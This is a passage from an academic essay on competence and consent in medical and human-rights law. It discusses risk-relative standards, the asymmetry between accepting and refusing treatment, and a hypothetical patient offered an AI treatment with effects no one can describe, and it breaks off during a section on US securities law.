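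Sales and Simler relied partly on precedent. European judges had already found that some people without legal capacity were not deprived of liberty, because they accepted their situation. One was a woman in a Swiss nursing home who said she had no reason to be unhappy and agreed to stay. Sales and Simler also argued that whether someone experiences a place as a home or as detention is a basic part of human life. People whose understanding is otherwise badly impaired can have meaningful views about it, and respecting their dignity means giving those views weight.

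The judges said that compliance alone may count for little, particularly if sedatives could be suppressing objections, and that nobody should infer consent when there is serious doubt about what someone feels. Under the minister's plan, a change in the person's wishes would prompt a review, and there would be a formal review at least once a year. Three charities had argued that carers would misread people who have trouble communicating. Sales and Simler accepted that it would often be difficult to tell what these people feel, but didn't think this was a reason to ignore the views of people who can express them.

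### Wells's criticism

The legal scholar Craig Wells (2026), in *Contentment is not consent*, argues that the judges have confused consent, which is an act, with contentment, which is a state. A person can be content without having permitted anything. Wells also regards capacity as part of what makes an act consent, and he draws on the philosopher Tom Dougherty, who requires the person to understand the risks, benefits and alternatives.

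A contented person may also be happy about something other than her confinement. Wells imagines someone who is happy because she loves the garden, the routine and her favourite member of staff, but who doesn't know the door is locked. In an earlier case, *A Primary Care Trust v LDV*, a judge said that a woman consenting to such arrangements in a hospital needed to understand the restrictions themselves, including that the police might bring her back if she left.

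He also objects that the ruling treats disabled people unequally. European judges have held that competent adults kept the protection of Article 5 even when they voluntarily gave themselves up to detention. A disabled person can now lose that protection because the people who confine her infer that she is happy. Wells describes a man who was breaking objects and hitting his head on hard surfaces while his care provider thought he was content. The safeguards allowed his family to be heard, and the family was right that he was unhappy. Wells would keep the safeguards and treat contentment as a reason for lighter reviews and as evidence of the person's best interests.

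The judges can reply that they were defining a term in human rights law. They call "valid consent" under Article 5 an autonomous concept and distinguish it from a waiver of a Convention right, which must be "free and fully informed" and ordinarily requires capacity. They also point to other protections for people in care, including the right to private life and regular reviews of care plans. In Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI resources*, a barrister who acted for the Attorney General suggests that worried readers consider how to fulfil what he calls the promises about these wider safeguards.

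Wells seems right that the judges are not describing consent in the ordinary sense. His contrast between acts and states is not quite enough to show this, because philosophers such as Hurd think consent is a state of mind. But even on Hurd's view, that state would have to be something like a willingness to let others act, and enjoying a garden does not amount to being willing to be locked in. The judges may still have read the Convention correctly, since it might sensibly give weight to a person's happiness, even if "consent" is a misleading name for it.

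### What the ruling would mean for Maya

The ruling changes when confinement counts as a deprivation of liberty, but it doesn't change the Mental Capacity Act's test of capacity. A surgeon still can't treat a patient's cheerful mood as consent to an operation. The judges acknowledged that their approach could logically extend to hospitals and every other care setting (the passage is reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*), but even there it would apply only to confinement.

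It does show that a court will sometimes attach serious legal consequences to an agreement made with very little understanding. The argument for doing so depends on what the agreement is about. A resident who likes her home is judging something she experiences every day, and if she stops liking it, her carers can notice and reconsider. Maya would be agreeing in advance to a change she has never experienced and could not reverse.

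Maya might well be content after the treatment, but that would be weak evidence that she had been right to accept it. Sales and Simler give little weight to a resident's compliance when medication may have suppressed her objections. A treatment that alters how Maya thinks could likewise cause her to approve of it, and nobody could tell from her approval alone whether it had.

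## Raising the standard as the stakes rise

Many clinicians and courts require a patient to show greater decision-making ability when her decision is more dangerous. Someone choosing between two similar antibiotics may need very little, while someone who wants doctors to withdraw life support may have to show much more. This is called a risk-relative standard, or sliding scale, and it is how the doctors could find Hansel incompetent and Gretel competent when the two were equally able. In Maya's case the possible harm has no known limit, so it is unclear how high the standard would rise.

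### Drane's three levels and *Re T*

In 1984 the bioethicist James Drane proposed a sliding scale for competence with three levels. The lowest is for treatments that are safe and plainly good for the patient, who only has to be aware of her situation and go along with what the doctor proposes. The middle level is for treatments with greater risks or less certain benefits, and it requires her to understand the options and their likely outcomes and decide on that basis. The strictest is for very dangerous choices that seem irrational to doctors and most other people, such as refusing a simple cure for a fatal infection. She must then appreciate what the choice means for her own life and be able to defend it in terms of her own beliefs and values.

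People with quite limited abilities can meet the standard when the stakes are low. *Decision-Making Capacity to Refuse Treatment at the End of Life* (2022) notes that even people with moderate mental disabilities count as competent to decide whether to have a cavity treated.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave the scale its best-known defence in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They argued that tests of competence exist to balance people's freedom to run their own lives against their welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains that a society that cared only about freedom would test nobody and would honour any choice a patient managed to express. If the tests exist partly to protect people, it makes sense for them to be stricter when the danger is greater.

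English law took up the idea in the Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992). Miss T, who was 34 weeks pregnant, had severe pneumonia a few days after a road accident. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, but Miss T had never joined the faith. After spending time alone with her mother, and while taking a narcotic painkiller, Miss T told staff she did not want a blood transfusion. A doctor reassured her that Caesarean sections seldom required one, and she signed a refusal form that nobody had explained. Her baby was stillborn. She then became critically ill, and her father and boyfriend asked a court to let the hospital give her blood.

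The trial judge found that she had been capable of refusing but that her refusal did not cover this emergency. The Court of Appeal agreed that the hospital could treat her. Lord Donaldson thought the evidence would also have justified finding that she was unfit to decide, or that her mother's influence had invalidated the refusal. He told doctors in such cases to consider whether the patient's capacity was high enough for that decision: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." He also said that any doubt about how a patient has exercised her right to choose should count in favour of preserving life. But he maintained that a capable adult may refuse treatment for irrational reasons, or for none.

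### More ability or more evidence

Donaldson's remarks about greater capacity and about doubt correspond roughly to two versions of the risk-relative standard. In the substantive version, a graver decision requires more ability. In the epistemic version, the required ability stays the same, but the assessor needs stronger evidence that the person has it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her ability doesn't change if her admission to chef school depends on the next omelette. Under the substantive version, the school might require a student who succeeds 99 times out of 100. A school that followed the epistemic version would accept nine out of ten, but only after watching her make enough omelettes to be confident that she was that good.

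Philosophers dispute whether the two versions differ in practice. When a patient makes a dangerous choice, an assessor following either version will usually interview her for longer and ask harder questions. The versions give different results when the assessor has nothing left to find out. Suppose a woman with mild dementia has had the same doctor for 20 years, and the doctor can tell that her understanding is just above the ordinary requirement. On the epistemic version she is competent to make even a deadly choice, because the doctor is already sure that she meets the requirement. On the substantive version a deadly choice requires more understanding, so she may be incompetent to make it however well the doctor knows her.

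### Weighing the two mistakes

An assessor can err by honouring the choice of an incompetent person, who then comes to harm, or by overriding the choice of a competent person, who has a right to make it. Drane, Buchanan and Brock argued that as the danger grows, wrongly honouring a choice becomes the worse mistake, so the assessor should take more care to avoid it.

A simple formula shows how much the standard for competence should rise with the stakes. Let p be the probability that the person is competent, H the harm of honouring an incompetent choice and A the harm of overriding a competent one. Honouring the choice is a mistake only if the person is incompetent, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The expected harm of overriding it is p × A. Honouring the choice is therefore at least as good as overriding it when (1 − p) × H ≤ p × A, or equivalently when p ≥ H/(H + A).

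If H equals A, the assessor should honour the choice whenever p is at least 0.5. If H is nine times A, p must be at least 0.9, and if H is 99 times A, p must be at least 0.99.

The formula helps explain why doctors can normally presume that adults are competent. Suppose an assessor knew only that one person was a healthy elderly adult and another was a medical inpatient. Based on the rates of incapacity that Sessums and colleagues found, p would be about 0.97 for the healthy adult and 0.74 for the inpatient. The assessor should honour the healthy adult's choice until H reached about 35 times A, but the inpatient's only until H reached nearly three times A. If H were higher, she would need to learn more about the inpatient before honouring a choice.

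The formula omits the harm that being overridden does to an incompetent person. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (2015), the philosopher Govert den Hartogh describes a woman with dementia whose carers won't let her cook or spend her own money. She feels frustrated and no longer recognized as an equal, whether or not the carers are right about her abilities. Subtracting this harm from H somewhat lowers the probability the assessor needs.

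A more serious difficulty is that the formula supports the epistemic version. It sets how sure the assessor must be that someone meets the standard, but it doesn't imply that the standard itself should move. Yet in Berens and Kim's (2022) systematic review, *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, all seven publications that argue from the two mistakes defend the substantive version. One can adapt the argument to support that version by letting p be the chance that a person with a given level of ability will choose what serves her own aims. A larger H then requires a more able person, as in the stricter chef school. But this redefines competence as being likely to decide well rather than being able to decide. That definition would give much less protection to Donaldson's capable adult, who may refuse for no reason at all.

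### What divides the literature

Berens and Kim found 41 publications that argued for or against a risk-relative standard. Of these, 22 supported the substantive version, 12 supported only the epistemic version and seven supported neither. None of the critics attacked the epistemic version, and many adopted it because it allows risk to matter without changing what competence is.

An author's background assumptions predicted their conclusion remarkably well. The table covers the publications that stated or clearly used each assumption.

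| Background assumption | Publications | Supporting the substantive version |
|---|---|---|
| Competence depends partly on things outside the person, such as risk | 17 | 16 |
| Competence depends only on the person's abilities | 9 | 0 |
| A single judgment, taking in both ability and risk, settles who decides | 12 | 12 |
| Whether someone is competent and whether to respect her decision are separate questions | 7 | 0 |

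Some of this is true almost by definition. An author who thinks competence depends only on a person's abilities has already ruled out raising the requirement when the danger grows. So the table doesn't support either side, but it suggests that much of the dispute is about how to use the word "competence".

Den Hartogh argues that part of the dispute is purely verbal. Some critics of a variable standard would call a patient competent but override her refusal of treatment because it is too dangerous, while defenders would call her incompetent and override it for the same reason. Either way, she gets the treatment she refused. Critics disagree with defenders in substance only if they would never override a competent patient for her own good, however dangerous her choice.

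The most common argument for the substantive version, which Berens and Kim found in 17 publications, is that it fits how people already judge competence. This is rather weak support, because the critics object to that practice.

### What clinicians do

Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult Capacity Cases*, interviewed 26 psychiatrists in England, Scotland and New Zealand who help hospital teams assess patients. The psychiatrists described 73 cases they had found hard to judge. Several said they raised the threshold for capacity as the risk grew, and some of them cited the literature on sliding scales. Others said they kept the threshold the same but looked for more evidence. Nearly all agreed that a riskier decision called for a more intensive assessment and more effort to support the patient.

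In one case, an assessor found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the team had thought. A psychiatrist, who considered the lower risk significant, found that she had capacity. The case shows how a lower estimate of risk can contribute to a finding of capacity, but the effect can't be isolated because a different person made the second assessment and the staff had also become more flexible about her mealtimes.

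Some of the psychiatrists were uneasy about this. The law presumes that an adult has capacity, but they worried that patients with cognitive impairment ended up having to prove theirs when they made a risky choice. One psychiatrist admitted to finding people capable more readily than many colleagues did, probably from valuing autonomy more, which means a larger A in the formula. Two assessors could therefore agree about a patient's abilities and the danger she is in and still disagree about whether she has capacity.

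The interviews show that both versions are in use. The interviewees were experienced assessors discussing their hardest cases, so we can't tell from the interviews how often ordinary clinicians adjust the standard.

### Paternalism, circularity and complexity

The most common objections to the substantive version are that it is paternalistic and that it makes people competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, consider the second result incoherent. The worry about paternalism is partly about abuse, since a doctor who thinks a refusal is disastrous can set the standard so high that the patient fails, and then report that she was incompetent.

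Defenders reply that the danger of a choice is never enough to make someone incompetent, because she may still have the ability the choice demands. They add that a single fixed standard could be more paternalistic. If it were strict enough for life-and-death decisions, many people with mild impairments would lose the right to make small decisions that they now make well. Den Hartogh argues that if self-government were all that mattered, anyone who could tell two options apart and pick one would be competent, so anyone who asks for more, including the critics, is already giving some weight to welfare.

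This is a good answer to the claim that protecting people has no place in a test of competence, but it doesn't answer the worry about abuse. The person who estimates the danger is often the one whose advice the patient has rejected, and may have other reasons for caution. *Mental capacity and borderline personality disorder* (2017) cites a survey of clinicians who treat that condition, 85% of whom had practised in the past year in ways meant to relieve their anxiety about legal risk. When a patient with the disorder refuses life-saving treatment and her capacity is marginal, the cautious course is presumably to find her incapable. The psychiatrist George Szmukler instead suggests accepting the patient's account as adequate in marginal cases. By the formula, with p around 0.5, he would be right only if wrongly overriding her was at least as bad as wrongly letting her decide.

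Most doctors accept the principle that nobody should override a competent patient for her own good. The charge of circularity is that this principle forbids nothing if "competent" partly means that the choice is not too dangerous for someone of her ability, because every reason for overriding her has then already counted in deciding whether she is competent. Brock replied that his account would be empty only if its sole criterion for incompetence were other people's belief that they should set the choice aside, whereas it also examines the patient's abilities. His reply shows that the assessor is constrained, but it doesn't restore the principle, which was supposed to protect the patient after the assessor had judged her abilities.

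Den Hartogh accepts the charge even though he thinks risk should count. He would have doctors openly weigh ability, danger, the patient's own values and the invasiveness of the treatment, rather than sort patients into competent and incompetent. Fogal and Schwan later proposed something similar. The epistemic version avoids the circularity in another way. It defines competence without mentioning danger, so an assessor who overrides a competent patient has made a mistake, even if it was a reasonable one.

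Some critics think that complexity, rather than risk, explains why grave decisions seem to require more ability. Open-heart surgery is more dangerous than a flu vaccination, but it also gives the patient more to think about. The usual reply is that a decision's risk often doesn't match its complexity. Refusing a transfusion can be fatal but is easy to understand, while choosing between several safe diets may be complicated. Even some critics of the substantive version concede this.

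A complex explanation still requires more ability from the person deciding, whatever the danger. *Neuroethics and treatment without consent* (2025) reports that giving severely ill psychiatric patients more than basic information often leaves them unable to choose. But complexity is a poor guide in Maya's case, because what the AI can tell her is short and simple.

### Harms nobody can bound

For Maya, H is the harm she would suffer if she accepted the treatment without being competent to do so. Some of the treatment's effects are indescribable, so nobody can say how bad the worst of them might be. If A stays fixed while H grows, the required probability that she is competent rises towards 1. It is 0.999 when H is 999 times A, and 0.999999 when H is 999,999 times A. If H has no upper limit, no probability below 1 is enough.

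No assessment could make anyone that sure, given how often clinicians disagree about who is competent. Even if only one in 10,000 of the people who passed a far better test were incompetent, the test would not be good enough once H exceeded about 10,000 times A. Under the substantive version, the ability required keeps rising with H until it exceeds that of the most capable human. Either version would therefore disqualify Maya, her doctor and the judge who heard her case.

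Under the risk-relative standard, most ordinary adults are still competent to make nearly all the decisions they now face. They are incompetent only when the harm has no known limit. Many writers would take even this as a refutation because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of competence should be rejected if it doesn't count most ordinary adults as competent most of the time. But the standard would violate that requirement only if decisions with no known limit to the harm became common.

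More strangely, the argument gives no reason to doubt Maya. She answered every question in her interview well, and p may be as high for her as for anyone. The epistemic version would mean overriding a woman who is almost certainly competent, because of something nobody knows about the treatment. Interviewing her further would not reduce H.

### Keeping the standard within reach

One could put a ceiling on H, most naturally at the harm of death, since medicine already allows people to risk their lives. With a ceiling at 99 times A, for example, the required probability could never exceed 0.99, and a very thorough assessment might reach that for someone like Maya. But not everyone regards death as the worst outcome. Some dialysis patients choose to die because they find their lives unbearable, and doctors can accept their decisions as competent. Maya's treatment might leave her for many years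 in a state that she would now consider worse than death. A ceiling also stops the standard from rising where the danger is greatest, so an offer whose potential harm far exceeded the ceiling would require no more of her than one that just reached it.

Assessors could instead judge only the foreseeable risk. They already consider both the likelihood and severity of a harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm 9,000 times as bad as A gives an expected H of nine times A, so the required probability is a manageable 0.9. This is how patients can consent to a general anaesthetic, which occasionally kills someone. For Maya's treatment, however, no human can estimate either the chance or the severity. The AI might be able to, but the party making the offer would then supply the estimates that determine whether she is competent to accept it.

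An assessor could instead leave the indescribable effects out of H, as a court might if it counted only what humans can foresee. Maya would then probably pass, but this approach has the same flaw as the human standard of foreseeability, because both require less of her when the AI can explain less.

The most promising reply is to count the harm of refusing. So far A has stood for the wrong of overriding a competent person, but overriding Maya would also deprive her of a large chance of survival. If we score the wrong as 1 and the lost chance as 99, A becomes 100, and an H of 900 requires a probability of only 0.9 instead of about 0.999. H here has to be the harm left over after subtracting the extra years of life, since Maya would gain those even if she were incompetent. A fair assessment should include this correction, but the required probability still rises with H and is back at 0.999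 when H reaches 99,900.

It would stop the climb only if A had no known limit either. That may well be Maya's situation, because nobody can say how wonderful the indescribable effects could be. If both H and A are unbounded, H/(H + A) has no definite value, and the formula no longer shows whether she is competent.

Counting the harm of refusal also shows that the formula assumes overriding an incompetent person spares her the harm. This is often reasonable in an ordinary hospital, where a doctor or relative can see the danger that a confused patient has missed. But Maya's relatives can't foresee the treatment's effects any better than she can. They could protect her from the worst effects by refusing it for her, but they wouldn't know what benefits she was losing.

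## Competent to accept but not to refuse

If the standard for competence rises with the danger of a choice, a patient can, oddly, be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, imagines a patient called Joe whose doctors have found a cancer early. A simple, safe operation could save his life. Accepting it carries little risk, so Joe needs only modest ability to accept, but refusing it may kill him, so he needs much more ability to refuse. If his ability falls between the two levels, he meets only the standard for accepting.

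This asymmetry follows from the substantive version of the risk-relative standard, which 22 of the publications in Berens and Kim's review support. Buchanan and Brock openly accepted the asymmetry. Similarly, the law in many places lets adolescents consent to treatment but doesn't always let them refuse it. *Cake or Death?* (Lawlor, 2016) quotes the philosopher John Harris, who responded to one such case by calling the idea that anyone could be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it "palpable nonsense".

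### The same facts for either answer

Culver and Gert object that Joe has to understand the same things to accept sensibly as to refuse sensibly, namely what the operation involves and what the cancer will do without it. The Mental Capacity Act fits this view, since it counts the consequences of deciding either way as relevant information. If Joe has enough ability for one answer, he seems to have enough for the other. According to den Hartogh, the philosopher Mark Wicclair developed this argument most systematically.

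Brock replied that accepting and refusing involve different reasoning. Joe might accept because he wants to live and the operation is safe, or refuse because he thinks the surgeon is an impostor. An assessor who looks at his reasoning could find it adequate when he accepts and defective when he refuses. Den Hartogh similarly argues that if someone gets a sum wrong, we have some reason to doubt that he can do it, and if he gets it right straight away, we reasonably trust that he can.

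This is a good reason to look harder at a strange refusal, but it doesn't show that Joe would have been competent to accept. A right answer to a sum is unlikely to be luck because there are countless wrong ones, but Joe has only two possible answers, and a man whose paranoia comes and goes could give the sensible one by chance. If he can't reason reliably about the operation, that is also true when he says yes.

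### The tightrope and the cake

Lawlor thinks the objection confuses two claims. One is that Joe has less ability when he refuses than when he accepts. That would be absurd, and Lawlor knows of nobody who defends it. The other is that Joe's ability stays the same, but how much he needs depends on his answer. Joe understands the same facts whichever answer he gives, but this rules out only the first claim.

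Lawlor borrows an example from the philosopher Ian Wilks to show that the amount needed can change. A moderately reliable acrobat would be foolhardy to walk a tightrope without a safety net, but there is nothing wrong with her walking it with one. Wilks thinks we can correctly call her competent to walk the rope with the net but not without it, even though her skill is the same.

The philosopher Neil Manson had already objected that the example compares two performances, whereas Joe faces a single decision with two options. Lawlor therefore adds a joke by the comedian Eddie Izzard, in which a Church of England inquisition offers its victims "cake or death". This is a single, extremely easy decision, but choosing death by mistake would be very bad. Lawlor thinks it makes sense to require little competence of someone who chooses cake and considerably more of someone who chooses death.

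In *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense*, Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker (2022) reaffirm their earlier attack on Lawlor's argument. Douglas (2022) describes that attack in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*. Pickering and colleagues suspect that the tightrope example relies on confusing competence with safety, because a net makes the acrobat safer but no more competent. They also want an explanation of why risk should matter, not just examples in which it seems to. A harder decision might require more ability, but riskier decisions aren't always harder.

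Pugh finds another problem with the tightrope analogy. Part of being a competent tightrope walker is not falling off, so it is natural for danger to affect who counts as one. But deciding for oneself doesn't require avoiding harm. A smoker who knows what cigarettes do to him can make a fully autonomous decision to go on smoking, and our reason for respecting that decision isn't that we think it is good for him.

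The cake example is harder to dismiss, but Lawlor's continuation of it suggests a better explanation. He imagines a man who chooses death over cake and, when asked whether he knows what death is, says no, but he is trying to lose weight and thought it might be less fattening. This man isn't competent to choose either option. If he had said "cake", we could have given it to him without checking, because his misunderstanding would have done no harm. We question people who choose death because we suspect a mistake. If the man turned out to fully understand death, we would still be very reluctant to kill him, but it is not clear why we should say he lacked an ability.

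Lawlor also concedes that a higher standard for refusal achieves little once an assessor knows how able the patient is. If Joe's doctors already know they will accept his consent but ignore his refusal, they deceive him by asking him to choose.

### A stricter test or a better one

Douglas tries to keep the asymmetry without claiming that refusing takes more ability. He distinguishes the true standard of competence, the level of ability that makes a person's decision autonomous, from the test for competence, what the person has to show before others treat his decision as autonomous, such as a score on the MacCAT-T. People can't choose the true standard, but they can decide how demanding to make the test, and Douglas argues that it should be more demanding for refusals.

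Suppose 100 patients like Joe refuse the operation, and 80 of them are truly competent. The table gives invented results for three ways of testing them.

| Test | Incompetent refusals honoured | Competent refusals overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| Strict | 2 of 20 | 20 of 80 |
| More thorough | 2 of 20 | 4 of 80 |

Under the lenient test, ten incompetent patients who refuse an operation go without treatment that might have saved them. If the same ten had accepted, they would have had a beneficial operation, so wrongly judging them competent would have done little harm. Douglas concludes that doctors should worry more about passing incompetent patients when they refuse than when they accept. He assumes that the treatment on offer is usually good for the patient, and defends this by pointing out that professionals have a duty to offer only such treatments, usually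 comply with it and are fairly reliable judges of what helps.

Pugh objects that this counts only one of the harms. Moving from the lenient test to the strict one protects eight incompetent patients, but it also means operating on 16 additional competent patients against their will. Pugh thinks respecting autonomous choices takes priority over protecting people's interests, so he won't assume that protecting the eight justifies overriding the 16. Douglas recognizes that overriding a competent person is a mistake, but he doesn't consider how much worse that mistake becomes when the patient refuses. If a competent Joe accepts and the doctors wrongly find him incompetent, he will probably get the operation anyway. If he refuses and they make the same error, they will operate against his will. In the earlier error-balancing formula, raising both harms by the same proportion doesn't change the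 required probability.

Pugh would instead keep the pass mark where it is and gather better evidence when the decision is dangerous, as in the last row of the table. He adapts an example from the official guidance on the Mental Capacity Act. Elliot has agreed to live in a care home, but after breaking his leg he tells hospital staff that he won't go back. The nurses think he may be depressed and confused. A psychiatrist might establish that he isn't depressed, which would keep the staff from wrongly overriding him. His daughter might report that he is contradicting everything he has said before, which would be a reason to talk to him further before accepting his refusal. Better evidence can therefore prevent staff from wrongly overriding a refusal or wrongly accepting one, while a higher pass mark prevents some wrongly accepted refusals but causes more to be wrongly overridden.

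Doctors can't investigate every patient this thoroughly. Investigating takes time and money, can be distressing, and may lead patients to distrust their own judgment. Pugh thinks it is justified despite these drawbacks when Joe refuses, but perhaps not when he accepts.

Wilks denied that there is a real difference between testing people less carefully and holding them to a lower standard. He argued that a teacher who sets an easier exam requires less of her students for the same grade. Pugh answers that a student who passes an easy exam without learning the material still hasn't learned it. This seems right, and it applies to Lawlor's example too. If the man had said "cake" and nobody had questioned him, he still wouldn't have understood the choice.

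Pugh's view explains most of what doctors do with a patient like Joe. Its weakness is practical. The gain in the last row of the table depends on thorough assessments being more accurate, and Pugh admits that there is no gold standard for assessing capacity. Accepting the view also means giving up the claim that Joe could be competent to accept but not to refuse, because the two decisions would differ only in how much checking they need.

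### When the patient changes his mind

Suppose Joe refuses an operation, so his doctors assess him and find him incompetent. The next morning he agrees to it. If he were competent to accept but not to refuse, the doctors could treat his agreement as consent and operate. Den Hartogh thinks they would still need a legal representative's consent.

Den Hartogh's reason is that authority to make a choice doesn't depend on which option a person picks. If a government has authority to decide which side of the road people drive on, its decision counts whether it chooses left or right. Joe's assessors found that he could not make this choice with authority, and that finding applies whether he accepts or refuses. The asymmetry appears only because everyone presumes that adults are competent, and a patient who refuses his doctor's advice may give others a reason to question that presumption, while one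 who agrees does not. Den Hartogh would not remove the asymmetry by assessing everybody, which he considers extremely paternalistic.

He does let danger affect the standard in another way. If one option is very harmful, the whole choice may require more ability, whichever option the patient prefers. A patient may be able to choose among three reasonable treatments but not among those three and a fourth that would ruin him.

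Together, den Hartogh and Pugh give a convincing account of Joe's case. His refusal is a reason to assess him carefully, and the result then applies whether he accepts or refuses. Some patients who accept will be incompetent without anyone noticing, but this is tolerable as long as what they accept is safe.

### Refusing without competence

Wells argues against the assumption, made by everyone so far, that a refusal requires competence. Consent gives another person a permission he did not have, and Wells thinks giving it requires capacity. Refusal only withholds that permission. The surgeon still lacks it, as he did before he asked, so a refusal can have force even when the person refusing could not have validly consented.

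Wells draws on Dougherty, who describes a patient and a medic with no shared language. According to Dougherty, the patient can't give valid consent, however much goodwill there is between them, and the medic has to justify any treatment by the patient's interests. But if the patient pushed the medic's hand away, the medic would know well enough that he objected. This view reverses the asymmetry in Joe's case, because he would need competence to accept the operation but not to refuse it.

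However, a refusal can carry weight without being decisive. A toddler who screams at the sight of a needle is objecting, but his parents may still be right to have him vaccinated. Wells himself quotes the code of practice for England's Mental Health Act, under which a person who lacks capacity can neither consent to treatment nor refuse it. Doctors may have a justification for treating an incompetent patient that doesn't depend on her permission, so her refusal doesn't necessarily rule out treatment.

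A refusal made without capacity may still count for a great deal. Wells describes the *Wye Valley* case, in which a man without capacity did not want the amputation his doctors recommended. The judge held that the man's wishes were as important to him as anyone else's are to them, and that his religious beliefs deserved weight even though he was ill. His settled wishes and beliefs outweighed the medical case for operating.

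*Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia*, which draws on interviews, reports no forced treatment in its clinical cases. One patient with severe cognitive deficits refused treatment for a serious but not life-threatening disease, and the refusal was consistent with the patient's earlier statements. The study also notes that overriding a refusal can do more harm than respecting it.

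Navin, Brummett and Wasserman (2022), in *Three kinds of decision-making capacity for refusing medical interventions*, take a position between Wells's and the usual one. The usual test is for what they call comparative capacity, which involves weighing the options against one another. They think a patient who lacks some of the abilities this requires may still have the authority to refuse on either of two grounds. One is an overriding objection to a burden that comes with every treatment. For example, a woman who can't compare three kinds of chemotherapy may know that all of them involve long hospital stays and that she isn't willing to leave home again. The other is an overriding goal that the treatment would defeat, such as staying lucid until a son arrives.

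These patients need to understand less than Joe does, but they still need to understand something. The woman, for example, has to know that chemotherapy would take her away from home. Navin and colleagues therefore lower the requirement for some refusals and explain why, whereas on Wells's view a person can object without meeting any requirement.

### How the asymmetry flips for Maya

Joe's doctors can be suspicious of a refusal because they know the operation is safe, but nobody knows whether Maya's treatment is safe. Refusing it leaves her with a 10% chance of living another five years, which is terrible, but she understands what it means. Accepting it raises the chance to 90% but exposes her to effects on her thinking that might be worse than death. If the standard for competence rises with the worst possible harm, it will be higher for accepting than for refusing, so Maya could be competent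 to refuse the treatment but not to accept it.

Douglas's argument also reverses if we drop his assumption that the treatment on offer is usually good for the patient. The worse mistake would then be to honour an incompetent person's acceptance, since that could expose them to an irreversible catastrophe. The assumption is reasonable for surgeons because other people can check how their patients fare. An AI might have an excellent record of curing disease, but humans could not use that record to judge effects they can't describe. Someone who trusted the AI anyway would still make the assumption, and would again see Maya's refusal as the dangerous answer. So whether accepting or refusing should require more competence depends largely on how far we trust the party making the offer.

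On Pugh's view, Maya's assessors should look for the best evidence of her competence whichever answer she gives, because both of her options are grave. They have already done so and found nothing wrong with her thinking.

The objection from Culver and Gert leads to a more worrying result. If Maya isn't competent to accept because she can't understand the effects, she isn't competent to refuse either, because she might be giving up something wonderful that she can't understand. On den Hartogh's account, the dangerous option can raise the standard of competence for the whole choice. Before the AI spoke to her, Maya was competent to decide how to live with her disease. Its offer could make her incompetent to refuse it, and the decision would pass to somebody else, who might have her treated against her will. An AI should not be able to deprive people of their right to refuse by proposing something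 they can't comprehend.

### What a veto would protect and cost

The obvious protection is a veto that doesn't require competence. If Maya says no, the AI may not treat her, however badly she understands what she is refusing. This fits Wells's idea that a refusal merely withholds permission, but goes further than Wells by making the refusal final. The veto would protect her even if everyone failed the test of competence, and the AI couldn't get around it by arguing for a harder test.

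A final veto would be hard to defend for Joe. The usual reason for overriding an incompetent patient's refusal is that someone else can see what is good for the patient. If every refusal were final, doctors would probably have had to let Miss T, the patient in *Re T*, die, although she had refused blood while on a painkiller and after time alone with her mother. Her doctors knew what a transfusion would do. No human knows what Maya's treatment would do to her mind, so a relative or judge who overrode her refusal would not know better than she did. Only the AI could know better, and the veto exists to protect her from the AI.

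Among 100 people in Maya's situation, about 90 would be alive in five years if they all accepted and about 10 if they all refused. If the indescribable effects were harmless, the veto would allow about 80 avoidable deaths.

Whether refusing is better depends on two unknown numbers, q and L. Suppose five more years of good life are worth 1, dying sooner is worth 0, and a terrible survival is worth −L. Let q be the probability that the treatment makes survival terrible. Accepting is then worth 0.9 × (1 − q − qL) and refusing is worth 0.1, so refusing is better when q is greater than about 0.89/(1 + L). That threshold is about 0.89 if a terrible survival is no worse than death (L = 0), and about 0.009 if L is 99. Maya can't estimate q or L, and passing a harder test of competence would not help her estimate them.

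A veto would also be open to abuse. Anyone who wanted Maya dead would only need to frighten her into refusing, and no assessor could override her refusal by finding her confused. Two safeguards would not require her to understand the treatment's effects. At a minimum, someone should check that she knows she is refusing this treatment and that nobody is pressuring her. Because her disease is slow, the AI could also keep the offer open so that she could change her mind while she was still well enough to benefit.

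The veto does nothing for Maya if she wants the treatment. If she is competent only to refuse, her consent does not permit the AI to treat her, so unless someone else can authorize the treatment, she will die of her disease whatever she says. Lawlor's complaint about offering Joe a choice when the doctors would honour only a yes applies here too, since the AI would honour only a no. Someone else might be able to authorize the treatment, in which case Maya's yes would count as assent.

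## How financial law decides who may take risks they cannot judge

Financial regulators have long dealt with people who want to accept offers they can't properly evaluate. A saver may want to buy part of a private company whose accounts she has never seen, or a contract whose payments follow a formula she can't work out. The law doesn't require a psychiatrist to assess her first, but relies mainly on two other devices. One restricts the riskiest offers to certain buyers. The other, a suitability duty, forbids a seller or adviser to recommend something that doesn't fit the client. Neither depends on finding anything wrong with the client's mind, so both are worth testing on Maya's case.

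### Investors who can fend for themselves

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public must first register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and disclose information about its business and finances. The Act exempts transactions "not involving any public offering" but doesn't define that phrase. The Supreme Court gave the leading interpretation in *SEC v. Ralston Purina Co.* (1953).

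Ralston Purina, a maker of animal feed and cereal, sold nearly $2 million of its own stock to employees over four years without registering it, according to Quimbee's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Ralston Purina Co*, a summary for law students. The company said it had offered the stock only to "key employees", but the case note *Corporations* reports that there were about 500 of them in a workforce of 7,000. The buyers included a stenographer, an electrician and a bakeshop foreman. Two lower courts accepted that the offering was private.

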